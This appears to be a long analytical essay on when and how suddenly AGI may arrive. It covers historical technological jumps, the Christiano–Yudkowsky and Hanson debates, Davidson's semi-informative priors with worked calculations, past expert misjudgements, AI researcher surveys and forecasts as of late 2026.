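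### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, each measure had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or one jump every thousand years. These jumps still made up 14 per cent of the progress in the average measure, because each one delivered at least a century of progress at once. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

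These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for inventions that might have caused jumps, offered the public a bounty for suggestions, and then picked measures for which they could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit. A few jumps may still be missing, because the group studied some measures over only part of their history. Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

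Some researchers doubt that performance ever jumps. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, wrote that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps. They argued that steady progress can look like a leap when a technology improves quickly and its records have gaps. Missing data may explain some of the older cases, but it can't explain the atomic bomb, because nobody in 1944 had an unrecorded explosive with a thousand times the power of TNT.

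The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, including aluminium, condoms and roller coasters. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had plausibly jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of these big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 per cent of the 50.

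Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his verdicts are rougher because they depend on his own impressions. For example, he counted the transistor as a possible big jump because of the 1959 version that chips now use, but the amount of computation a dollar could buy rose no faster than usual around that time.

A technology can jump at any point in its history, so the chance of a jump is different from the chance that AGI will arrive in one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a large jump in a given 20-year period is about 2 per cent. But if AGI is a fixed level on some long scale of ability, the chance that people will pass that level during a jump is best estimated from the same data as 14 per cent, the share of progress that came from jumps. This second chance is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether AGI will arrive suddenly. Given how AI Impacts chose its measures,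 14 per cent is probably too high as a starting point, but anyone with a specific reason to think AI is unusual could still end up above it.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

Rick Korzekwa, one of the study's main authors, later described four patterns in how major inventions arrive in the AI Impacts post that distinguished uncertain scientists from confused ones. He based the patterns on his general impression and did not test them statistically, and most of his examples were originally candidates for sudden jumps.

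Korzekwa's first pattern is that the first version of a technology is nearly always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across the ocean ended in a crash landing in Ireland. He explains that inventors trying to reach a milestone sacrifice everything else to get there. He thinks the atomic bomb was the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon from the start. AGI could be another if a government paid for a similar project.

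The second pattern is that progress then speeds up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Korzekwa suggests that a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. He concedes that computer hardware is a counterexample, since it improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes of technology.

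Korzekwa's third pattern is that progress has often sped up before the famous invention. One of his examples is the Haber process, which he dates to 1920, after two rival processes that he dates to 1910 and 1912. The Haber process dates from 1909, but the rivals were presumably the electric-arc and cyanamide processes, which factories were already using by about 1905. The example still fits because the rivals came first. Korzekwa also offers a mundane explanation, which is that nearly all technology was speeding up between 1700 and 1950.

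His last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the first bomb to fail completely. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body, and disputes of this kind helped delay the drug by ten years. But experts also disagree about plenty of things that never work, so the current disagreement among AI researchers is only weak evidence about whether AGI is near or far off.

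If AGI follows these patterns, the first version will be slow, expensive or unreliable, and much better versions will soon follow. One reader of the post objected that AI may be more like big ships and buildings, where people mostly make larger versions of what they already have. Korzekwa thought this unlikely because powerful AI is worth much more than a tall building, so people have a stronger reason to build it as soon as they can.

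### Christiano: valuable things arrive gradually

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AGI will arrive suddenly. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said that useful inventions generally take a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the reward is larger. He expects that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, thousands of well-paid people will have spent years looking for improvements. They will already have found the easy ones, so he thinks a small group is unlikely to find a shortcut that puts it far ahead.

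He doesn't count the Wright brothers as evidence against his view. They could pull ahead because few people were competing with them, since an early aeroplane wasn't worth much. He explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players in 2016, in a similar way. A large laboratory had taken over a problem on which the best previous work came from individual programmers. Even so, he thinks AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend.

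AI Impacts' data give him some support. Sixteen of its measures were of product features that were not the main reason for making the product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Progress seems to be smoother when people care directly about what is measured, as they would with the usefulness of AI.

The gradual progress Christiano describes could still be extremely fast. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into one year. He claims that people would see the early doublings happen, and that a system able to improve itself beyond recognition in a day would come years after one that could do so in a month.

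### Yudkowsky: secrets and thresholds

Yudkowsky replies that an invention's forerunner can have nearly all of its parts but almost none of its effect. An hour before Fermi's nuclear pile reached a chain reaction, it was slightly too small and produced no useful power. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not achieved even a tenth of what humans have in space travel.

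Christiano replies to the last example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being good at engineering, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. He therefore expects a long series of AI systems, each a little more useful than the one before. Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows about intelligence. Like Byrnes, he infers that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities at once, and he thinks AI researchers might come across such a change.

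Yudkowsky also doubts that a crowded field has nothing left to discover. The Wrights' spending was a tiny part of what the world spent on transport, and a medium-sized team built AlphaGo while other companies invested billions in other kinds of software. He borrows the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for important facts that people could discover but hardly anyone knows. AI might become a trillion-dollar industry, but he thinks AGI could still come from an odd prototype that most of the industry had ignored.

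Events since 2021 have partly favoured Christiano. He expected annual investment in AI to grow from billions of dollars to trillions before the most dramatic changes, which Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled out. Spending on data centres has since grown a long way towards that level. But Christiano's forecast of AI revenue growth was too cautious. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, might quickly earn somewhat less than $10 million a year, with revenue then doubling annually. That would have been less than $160 million a year after four doublings, but by the end of 2025 companies were selling AI programming tools at a rate of more than $1 billion a year.

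None of this refutes Yudkowsky's view, since he allowed that AI might look fairly ordinary until shortly before AGI. Christiano complained that this made the view almost impossible to test, and offered to bet on any technology question Yudkowsky chose. They had trouble finding one they clearly disagreed on.

### Should past jumps count at all?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in the later discussion that we can learn very little about AGI from the history of other technologies. He imagined an alien who visits in 1800 and announces that new physics will one day allow a bomb that can destroy a city. People who wanted to know whether the bomb might also destroy the Earth would learn more from even rough physics than from records of ships and buildings.

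The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to rely less on the record. But he saw nothing comparably new in AI, so he would start with a probability of about 5 per cent and change it only if someone gave him a specific reason. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worried that if ignorance of the details justifies giving AI more than 5 per cent, it also seems to justify doing so for every start-up that promises to revolutionise an industry. Thiel had invested in many such companies, and Karnofsky didn't think any of those making physical products had come close to achieving its vision.

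Karnofsky's point is a good one against anyone who argues only from ignorance. Yudkowsky has a specific reason, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, but it is a single case, and he and Christiano interpret it differently.

Nate Soares, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, thought the real disagreement was about how far AI had already come. In Christiano's view, researchers have nearly all the basic insights they need, and AlexNet was AI's equivalent of the Wrights' first flight. In Yudkowsky's view, large insights are still missing, and Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be one of them. Counting jumps in other technologies can't show which view is right.

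### Hanson: is AI research unusually lumpy?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes from a few big improvements rather than many small ones. He told Bergal (2019) in an interview that he expects plenty of warning before human-level AI because he doesn't think AI progress is lumpy. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

Hanson proposed a way to test his view. A bigger advance usually gets more citations from later papers, so citations roughly measure how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances. Citations are distributed among papers in a very similar way across academic fields, and Hanson said he would change his mind if recent machine learning research proved to be an exception. This is a clearer test than Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on, but citations mostly reflect what academics publish, and a company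 that made a decisive advance might keep it secret.

Robin Hanson doubts that AI progress will come in large jumps, because he thinks intelligence consists of many specialised tools. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and that we shouldn't expect intelligence to be different. The AI models of 2026 are some evidence against this argument, because one model can write software, prove theorems and translate languages. They are weaker evidence against his view about jumps, since developers could have reached such a general system through many small steps.

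In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that three things are each rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 1 in 20 chance and they were independent, all three would occur in 1 in 8,000 cases. But a reader pointed out that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI that could improve itself might advance very suddenly. If a broad technology were always lumpy, the chance of all three would be 1 in 400.

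### Reasons AI might be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that AGI is especially likely to involve a jump, and finds none of them convincing. One argument is that developers could run a vast number of copies as soon as they had a single AGI. The group answers that all software can be copied this way. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it can't create one. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

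Another argument for a sudden jump is that AI will improve itself. The group replies that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate everything else, so someone needs to show that this one would. It responds similarly to the possibility of a simple core, pointing out that people have invented many simple things and few have caused jumps.

The review predates the 2020 results. It calls jumps extremely rare and mentions only about five confirmed cases, so its starting estimate of how often they happen is now too low. The later results also strengthen one of the arguments it dismissed, that uneven skills can lead to jumps. For example, by the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to be allowed on the road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The group doubted that such cases often produce large jumps, but four of the ten large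 jumps happened in a similar way, when a technology that was already fast gained the range to cross an ocean.

The arrival of AGI likewise depends on whichever cognitive ability improves last, so the first AGI may be far better than people at many things from the start. As with the missile, people who watched the separate abilities would see this coming.

Much of the benefit would also arrive early, because people can do the parts of a task that the machine can't. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in how well cars find their way. But some skills can't be combined like this. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its quick reactions.

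### Choosing what to measure

Whether a technology jumped often depends on the measure used. The atomic bomb was 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power for its weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much destruction a dollar could buy. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that bombing with all the nuclear weapons made during the war would have cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

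AI Impacts has a theory of why value for money should rise more smoothly than performance. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets might jump, but buyers would also pay far more for the better gun, so their value for money would barely change. This supports Christiano only if people know about the threshold in advance, which they don't in the case of what Yudkowsky calls a secret.

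The size of a jump also depends on the choice of trend line. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing by a steady amount or a steady percentage. But the Royal Navy's largest ships fit a curve that rises ever more steeply, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

One critic of the approach argued that with enough hindsight and enough measures, people can make almost anything look continuous. He thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships improved over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of the earlier versions. Similarly, the laboratory that trained an AGI could see it as one more small improvement while everyone else was completely surprised, especially if the laboratory had kept the previous few models to itself.

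## Base rates and expert forecasts

Past technological jumps can help us estimate how suddenly AGI might arrive, but not when. To forecast the date, people have mostly used how long scientific fields take to reach ambitious goals and what experts believe.

### Treating AGI as one more scientific goal

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates how likely someone should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036 if they have been in isolation since 1956, the year a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use and whether AGI exists yet, but hears nothing about what AI can do.

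Tom Davidson was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. His definition of AGI also required it to do the work for no more than a human would cost, and allowed it to consist of many specialised programs working together.

He started from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without.

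For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020, 64 had failed. Laplace's rule makes the chance of another failure in 2021 65/66. The chance of failure in every year from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80 per cent. The rule therefore gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

This figure is too high, because the rule gives absurd results for the early years. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. If each month is a trial, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 per cent. Both problems come from giving the first trial even odds, whatever the task, and this starting assumption still makes the forecast too high after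 64 failures.

Davidson therefore let the starting odds vary. In his version, after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the first-trial probability, the chance that one year of serious effort would produce AGI, judged before any research has failed. The other input, *v*, is the number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before the research begins. A higher *v* means the forecaster holds the first guess more firmly. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

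Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson thought values of *v* between 0.5 and 1 were reasonable and mostly used 1. When *v* is 1, there is an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years.

### Four ways to guess the starting odds

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than anything else in the model, and nobody can measure it. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to give a first estimate.

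| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, hopeful estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
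| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class of transformative technologies sets an upper limit on the probability of AGI, because such transformations are rare and AGI in any given year must be less likely than a transformation of any kind. Davidson assumed that history contains two transformations comparable to AGI, and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. The class of current projects is a check on the method. By his count, scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten technologies that could transform society. If each of them had high odds under the model, it would predict several transformations a decade, but he expected fewer than one every twenty years.

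The figure for mathematics is based on the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

His favourite class depends on a list of successes in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report. He gives a median of 75 years for 11 examples. The list has ten entries, but the DNA entry has two possible end dates, and counting both produces 11 durations with that median. The shortest is 21 years, from 1930, when physicists did not yet know about the strong force that holds nuclei together, to the first nuclear power plant in 1951. The longest is 148 years, from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 per cent of America's power.

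The median of these periods shows roughly how long a field takes to change the world, which is usually longer than it takes to produce its first success. The period for steam starts when the first engine was already working. The one for flight runs from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, though the Wrights flew in 1903. The one for computers starts with a working machine in 1945 and ends when three billion people were using the internet. Davidson's AGI must also cost no more than a human worker, so it lies somewhere between a field's first success and the point at which it changes the world.

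The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out every field that failed. Davidson cut his estimate by a factor of three to allow for this. He also thought AGI might be unusually ambitious, or might require thousands of separate systems. He settled on about 1 in 300, which implies a 25 per cent chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research. He said people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

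### The chance of AGI by 2036

When *v* is 1, the fractions cancel as they did for Laplace. After *n* failed years, the chance of AGI within the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

At the end of 2020, *n* was 64 and there were 16 years left until the end of 2036. With *N* at 300, the chance was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 per cent. At the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures and ten years remain, so the chance is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. Other first-trial probabilities fall in a similar way:

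| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The estimate fell even though AI improved enormously in those six years. Almost all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance for a single year hardly changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, because the person in isolation has learned only that six more years passed without AGI. That wouldn't surprise someone who expected to wait centuries.

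Decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. In the model, 64 years of failure up to 2020 cut the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who gave AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2036 must either have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries or have relied on evidence that the model leaves out.

The failure to build AGI so far should greatly lower the forecasts of people who began with high hopes. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of being impossible and, if it was possible, a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year. By 2020 this person should think it 67 per cent likely that AGI is impossible and give it a 5.9 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who started with the same 20 per cent but a 1 in 50 chance for the first year should give AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2036, 7.9 per cent.

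Davidson meant his figure as a starting point, which people would then adjust by considering what AI can do. In 2021 he thought AI's abilities at the time should lower the estimate for the next few years. AI was not close to matching people at, for example, being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. By late 2026 AI models had proved several famous conjectures, so at least the last example has become much weaker.

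A chance of 2.6 per cent equals odds of about 1 to 37. For the direct evidence to raise that chance to 50 per cent, AI like today's would have to be about 37 times as likely to exist in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in a world that doesn't. One clever program probably wouldn't be evidence that strong, but everything AI has learned to do since 2020 may be. Someone who thinks, as Brooks does, that all this progress leads nowhere near AGI could reasonably stay close to the base rate.

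### The 8 per cent estimate

In 2021 Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, twice the figure from counting years. He also counted a trial each time the total work done by AI researchers grew by 1 per cent, which gave 8 per cent, and each time the computation used for the largest AI system grew by 1 per cent, which gave 15 per cent. Both quantities were growing quickly, so these methods give many more trials before 2036. He gave each of the three ways of counting an initial weight of 30 per cent and put the other 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. More cautious and more aggressive choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

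He added that if people could rule out AGI before the end of 2025, the 8 per cent would fall to 4.6 per cent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because some of his inputs are out of date. For example, one of his deliberately cautious forecasts for computation assumed that developers would spend $100 million on a single system by 2036, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

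A reader in the forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* objected that Davidson counted the same failures twice. He lowered the starting odds because AGI is "highly ambitious", but we may know this only because nobody managed it in 65 years. Davidson replied that people could have called AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He admitted that knowing about the later failures might still have made his range too low.

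Readers of the same Epoch AI guide on LessWrong disagreed about whether a year of research resembles a trial. One called the assumption obvious nonsense, arguing that the earliest attempts at any particular invention have essentially no chance and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites exist. Another replied that inventors often succeed by luck. Edison tried thousands of plant materials in his light bulbs and could have found a good one on the first day. The critic answered that Edison's trials came at the very end of the light bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making an electric light bulb, and people had been making poor ones for decades before Edison.

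The critic is right about how inventions happen, but correcting the mistake changes the estimate less than one might expect. Davidson also modelled AGI as a set of separate achievements, all of them necessary. This makes success very unlikely in the first decades and more likely later. If AGI still has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within a hundred years of 1956, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

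Those results assume that we have no idea how many achievements are missing, and a base rate cannot show the number. Knowing it could change them greatly. Under Laplace's original rule, AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. If three independent achievements were still missing in 2020 after 64 years of work on each, the chance would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

The nuclear chain reaction shows that a forecaster who relies only on a base rate can miss evidence that a breakthrough is near. With the same inputs and a start in 1934, Davidson's rule would have put the chance of a chain reaction in 1942 at 1 in 308, but Fermi could predict it from measurements of his smaller piles.

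### Three famous misjudgements

Fermi had been much less sure in 1939. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that experts usually can't tell when a breakthrough is close, even when they are about to make it themselves. His main examples were Fermi, Wilbur Wright and Ernest Rutherford, but their original remarks are less striking than the popular retellings.

At a dinner in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. In later testimony he remembered predicting that it would not happen in their lifetime, and in Orville's version the figure was a thousand years. All three accounts are memories from years afterwards, and they describe the brothers' mood as they went home after a disappointing season. The lecture Wilbur gave in Chicago a few weeks after that season is better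 evidence of his considered opinion, and it was too optimistic.

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and *The Times* reported it the next day. He was talking only about splitting atoms with protons, and he was right to call this a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy. His mistake was to treat the best method of 1933 as the only one, although physicists already knew about neutrons. People who expect language models to fall short of AGI could make the same mistake if they ignore other methods, and so be wrong about how soon AGI will come even if they are right about language models.

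The account of Fermi's forecast comes from Szilard's memoirs. Early in 1939, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him, put it at 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. At the time, nobody had shown that uranium releases spare neutrons when it splits. Experiments showed this within weeks, and Fermi began working on a reactor. Yudkowsky describes Fermi's estimate as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is equivalent but sounds much more like a blunder. If someone gives ten different things a 10 per cent chance each, one of them should happen. Yudkowsky also remembered reading that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but had lost the source.

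The three cases support only the weaker claim that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. None of them shows an expert carefully studying the right method and getting the date badly wrong. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Under Davidson's rule, the wait even grows. With *N* at 300 and *v* at 1, each year of failure adds a year to the median wait for AGI, which was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years now.

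### Early optimism about AI and fusion

Other experts have been too optimistic. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. When they proposed the workshop in 1955, they thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the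 general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Fusion researchers had similar hopes. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955 by predicting that people would control fusion within two decades. Around the same time, Spitzer planned to have a prototype power plant within ten years.

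These forecasters were leaders in their fields, as Fermi and Rutherford were. Simon and Newell had already written programs that proved theorems in logic. They had watched a computer do something that seemed to require intelligence, and they assumed the rest would be about as hard. Yudkowsky argues that the first impressive tasks computers manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, so early successes are a misleading guide to how hard the remaining tasks are.

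### What a collection of quotations can prove

Anyone can find quotations to support either side, because they already know what happened. People remember Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years because he flew two years later, and Simon's forecast of twenty years because the machines did not arrive. An engineer who said in 1850 that flight was fifty years away would have been about right, but nobody would repeat the forecast. These examples show that leading experts can be wrong by decades in either direction, but not how often this happens or which mistake people are making now.

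A fairer method is to collect every available forecast. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern, and experts' predictions looked much like other people's. A date 15 to 25 years away is soon enough to matter, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it, so the pattern suggests that many forecasters had little real evidence.

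At a conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent. It rose to about 70 per cent within months, and programs reached 90 per cent in 2019.

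He concluded that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years have no basis for confidence about ten years. That seems right about confident claims that AGI is far off, but it applies equally to confident claims that it is near. People can also know more about the long run than the short run. A doctor who does not know which illness a patient will get first can still be sure that the patient will not live to 150.

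### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 45 years. They asked others, picked at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave a 50% chance within about 120 years.

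An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers' numbers had no real basis. A milder explanation is that the second group's earlier answers pushed their later ones further into the future. Before answering about all occupations, they had to give dates for four particular jobs and then for one that they expected machines to take over especially late. Even so, the researchers cannot have thought much about a date that moves by 75 years when the wording changes.

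Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the even chance at 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For all occupations, the forecast did not reach an even chance until 2116, so the question's wording had almost as large an effect as in 2016.

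The surveyed researchers thought it would take more than twenty years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude solved one of these three years after the survey, by proving the Riemann hypothesis. This example is also hand-picked, and an event that people expect in twenty years can occasionally happen in three. But it concerns the kind of work in which AI has advanced most, so we should be wary of using the survey's other dates for research and software.

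The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brooks and Byrnes therefore shared the majority view among respondents at the time.

This result is compatible with AGI being near, since someone could believe that developers need one new idea and will find it next year. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since the surveys, developers have trained models much more heavily on problems with checkable answers and have learned to run large teams of them, and some respondents might count these as the new ideas they had in mind. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

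### Forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters now expect something like AGI within about three years, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast in late 2026 | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | At most an even chance before 2029 |
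| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive things that people typically can | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years away | Five to ten years, in 2025 |

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would be a greater achievement than AGI, whereas replacing the best AI researchers would be a narrower one. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027, and by November of that year he said "around 2030". The new dates rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

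Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Legg's bar is the lowest of the three, since a machine could reach it without matching the best people at anything. Digg reported his 65 per cent estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and he called the figure provisional. His view has changed little since 2011, the year before AlexNet, when he was already writing that human-level AI would probably arrive around 2028.

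Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By his standard, a machine that could do most office jobs but never produced an original scientific idea would not be AGI. In *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), The Free Press Journal quoted him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

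If Legg turns out to be right, the forecast he made in 2011 will look brilliant, but the same caution applies to it as to Wright's forecast of fifty years. Many people were naming dates in 2011, and somebody was bound to be close. Legg's consistency is better evidence than the date, because he has not simply followed the excitement about each new model.

The three forecasts are also not independent evidence, because the forecasters rely on the same research and results and may be wrong for the same reasons. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits when investors think AGI is close. But they also know about work inside their laboratory that outsiders can't see, which matters if Yudkowsky is right that the date depends on what the leading group knows, not the average researcher. In late 1942, for example, Fermi was a much better forecaster than any physicist outside the project.

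We can check these forecasts sooner than Simon's and Minsky's, which took a generation. If nothing like AGI exists at the end of 2029, all three forecasters will have been too optimistic and should revise their views substantially. Davidson's base rate would barely change, from 1 in 370 a year to 1 in 373.

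## What the progress of AI itself shows

Unlike Davidson's isolated forecaster, who never learns what AI can do, we can test the earlier claims about understanding, sudden jumps and copying against how AI has improved.

### Building AI without understanding it

In his December 2008 essay, Yudkowsky recalls talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky, who was "emphatically" not using them, answered that the man's ignorance could not be what made them work. In the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he compares many plans for AI to hitting the problem with a very big rock. One acquaintance, whose rock was money, insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as somebody agreed to pay. Yudkowsky also warns that even if such a plan worked, the builders could not predict that the result would be good.

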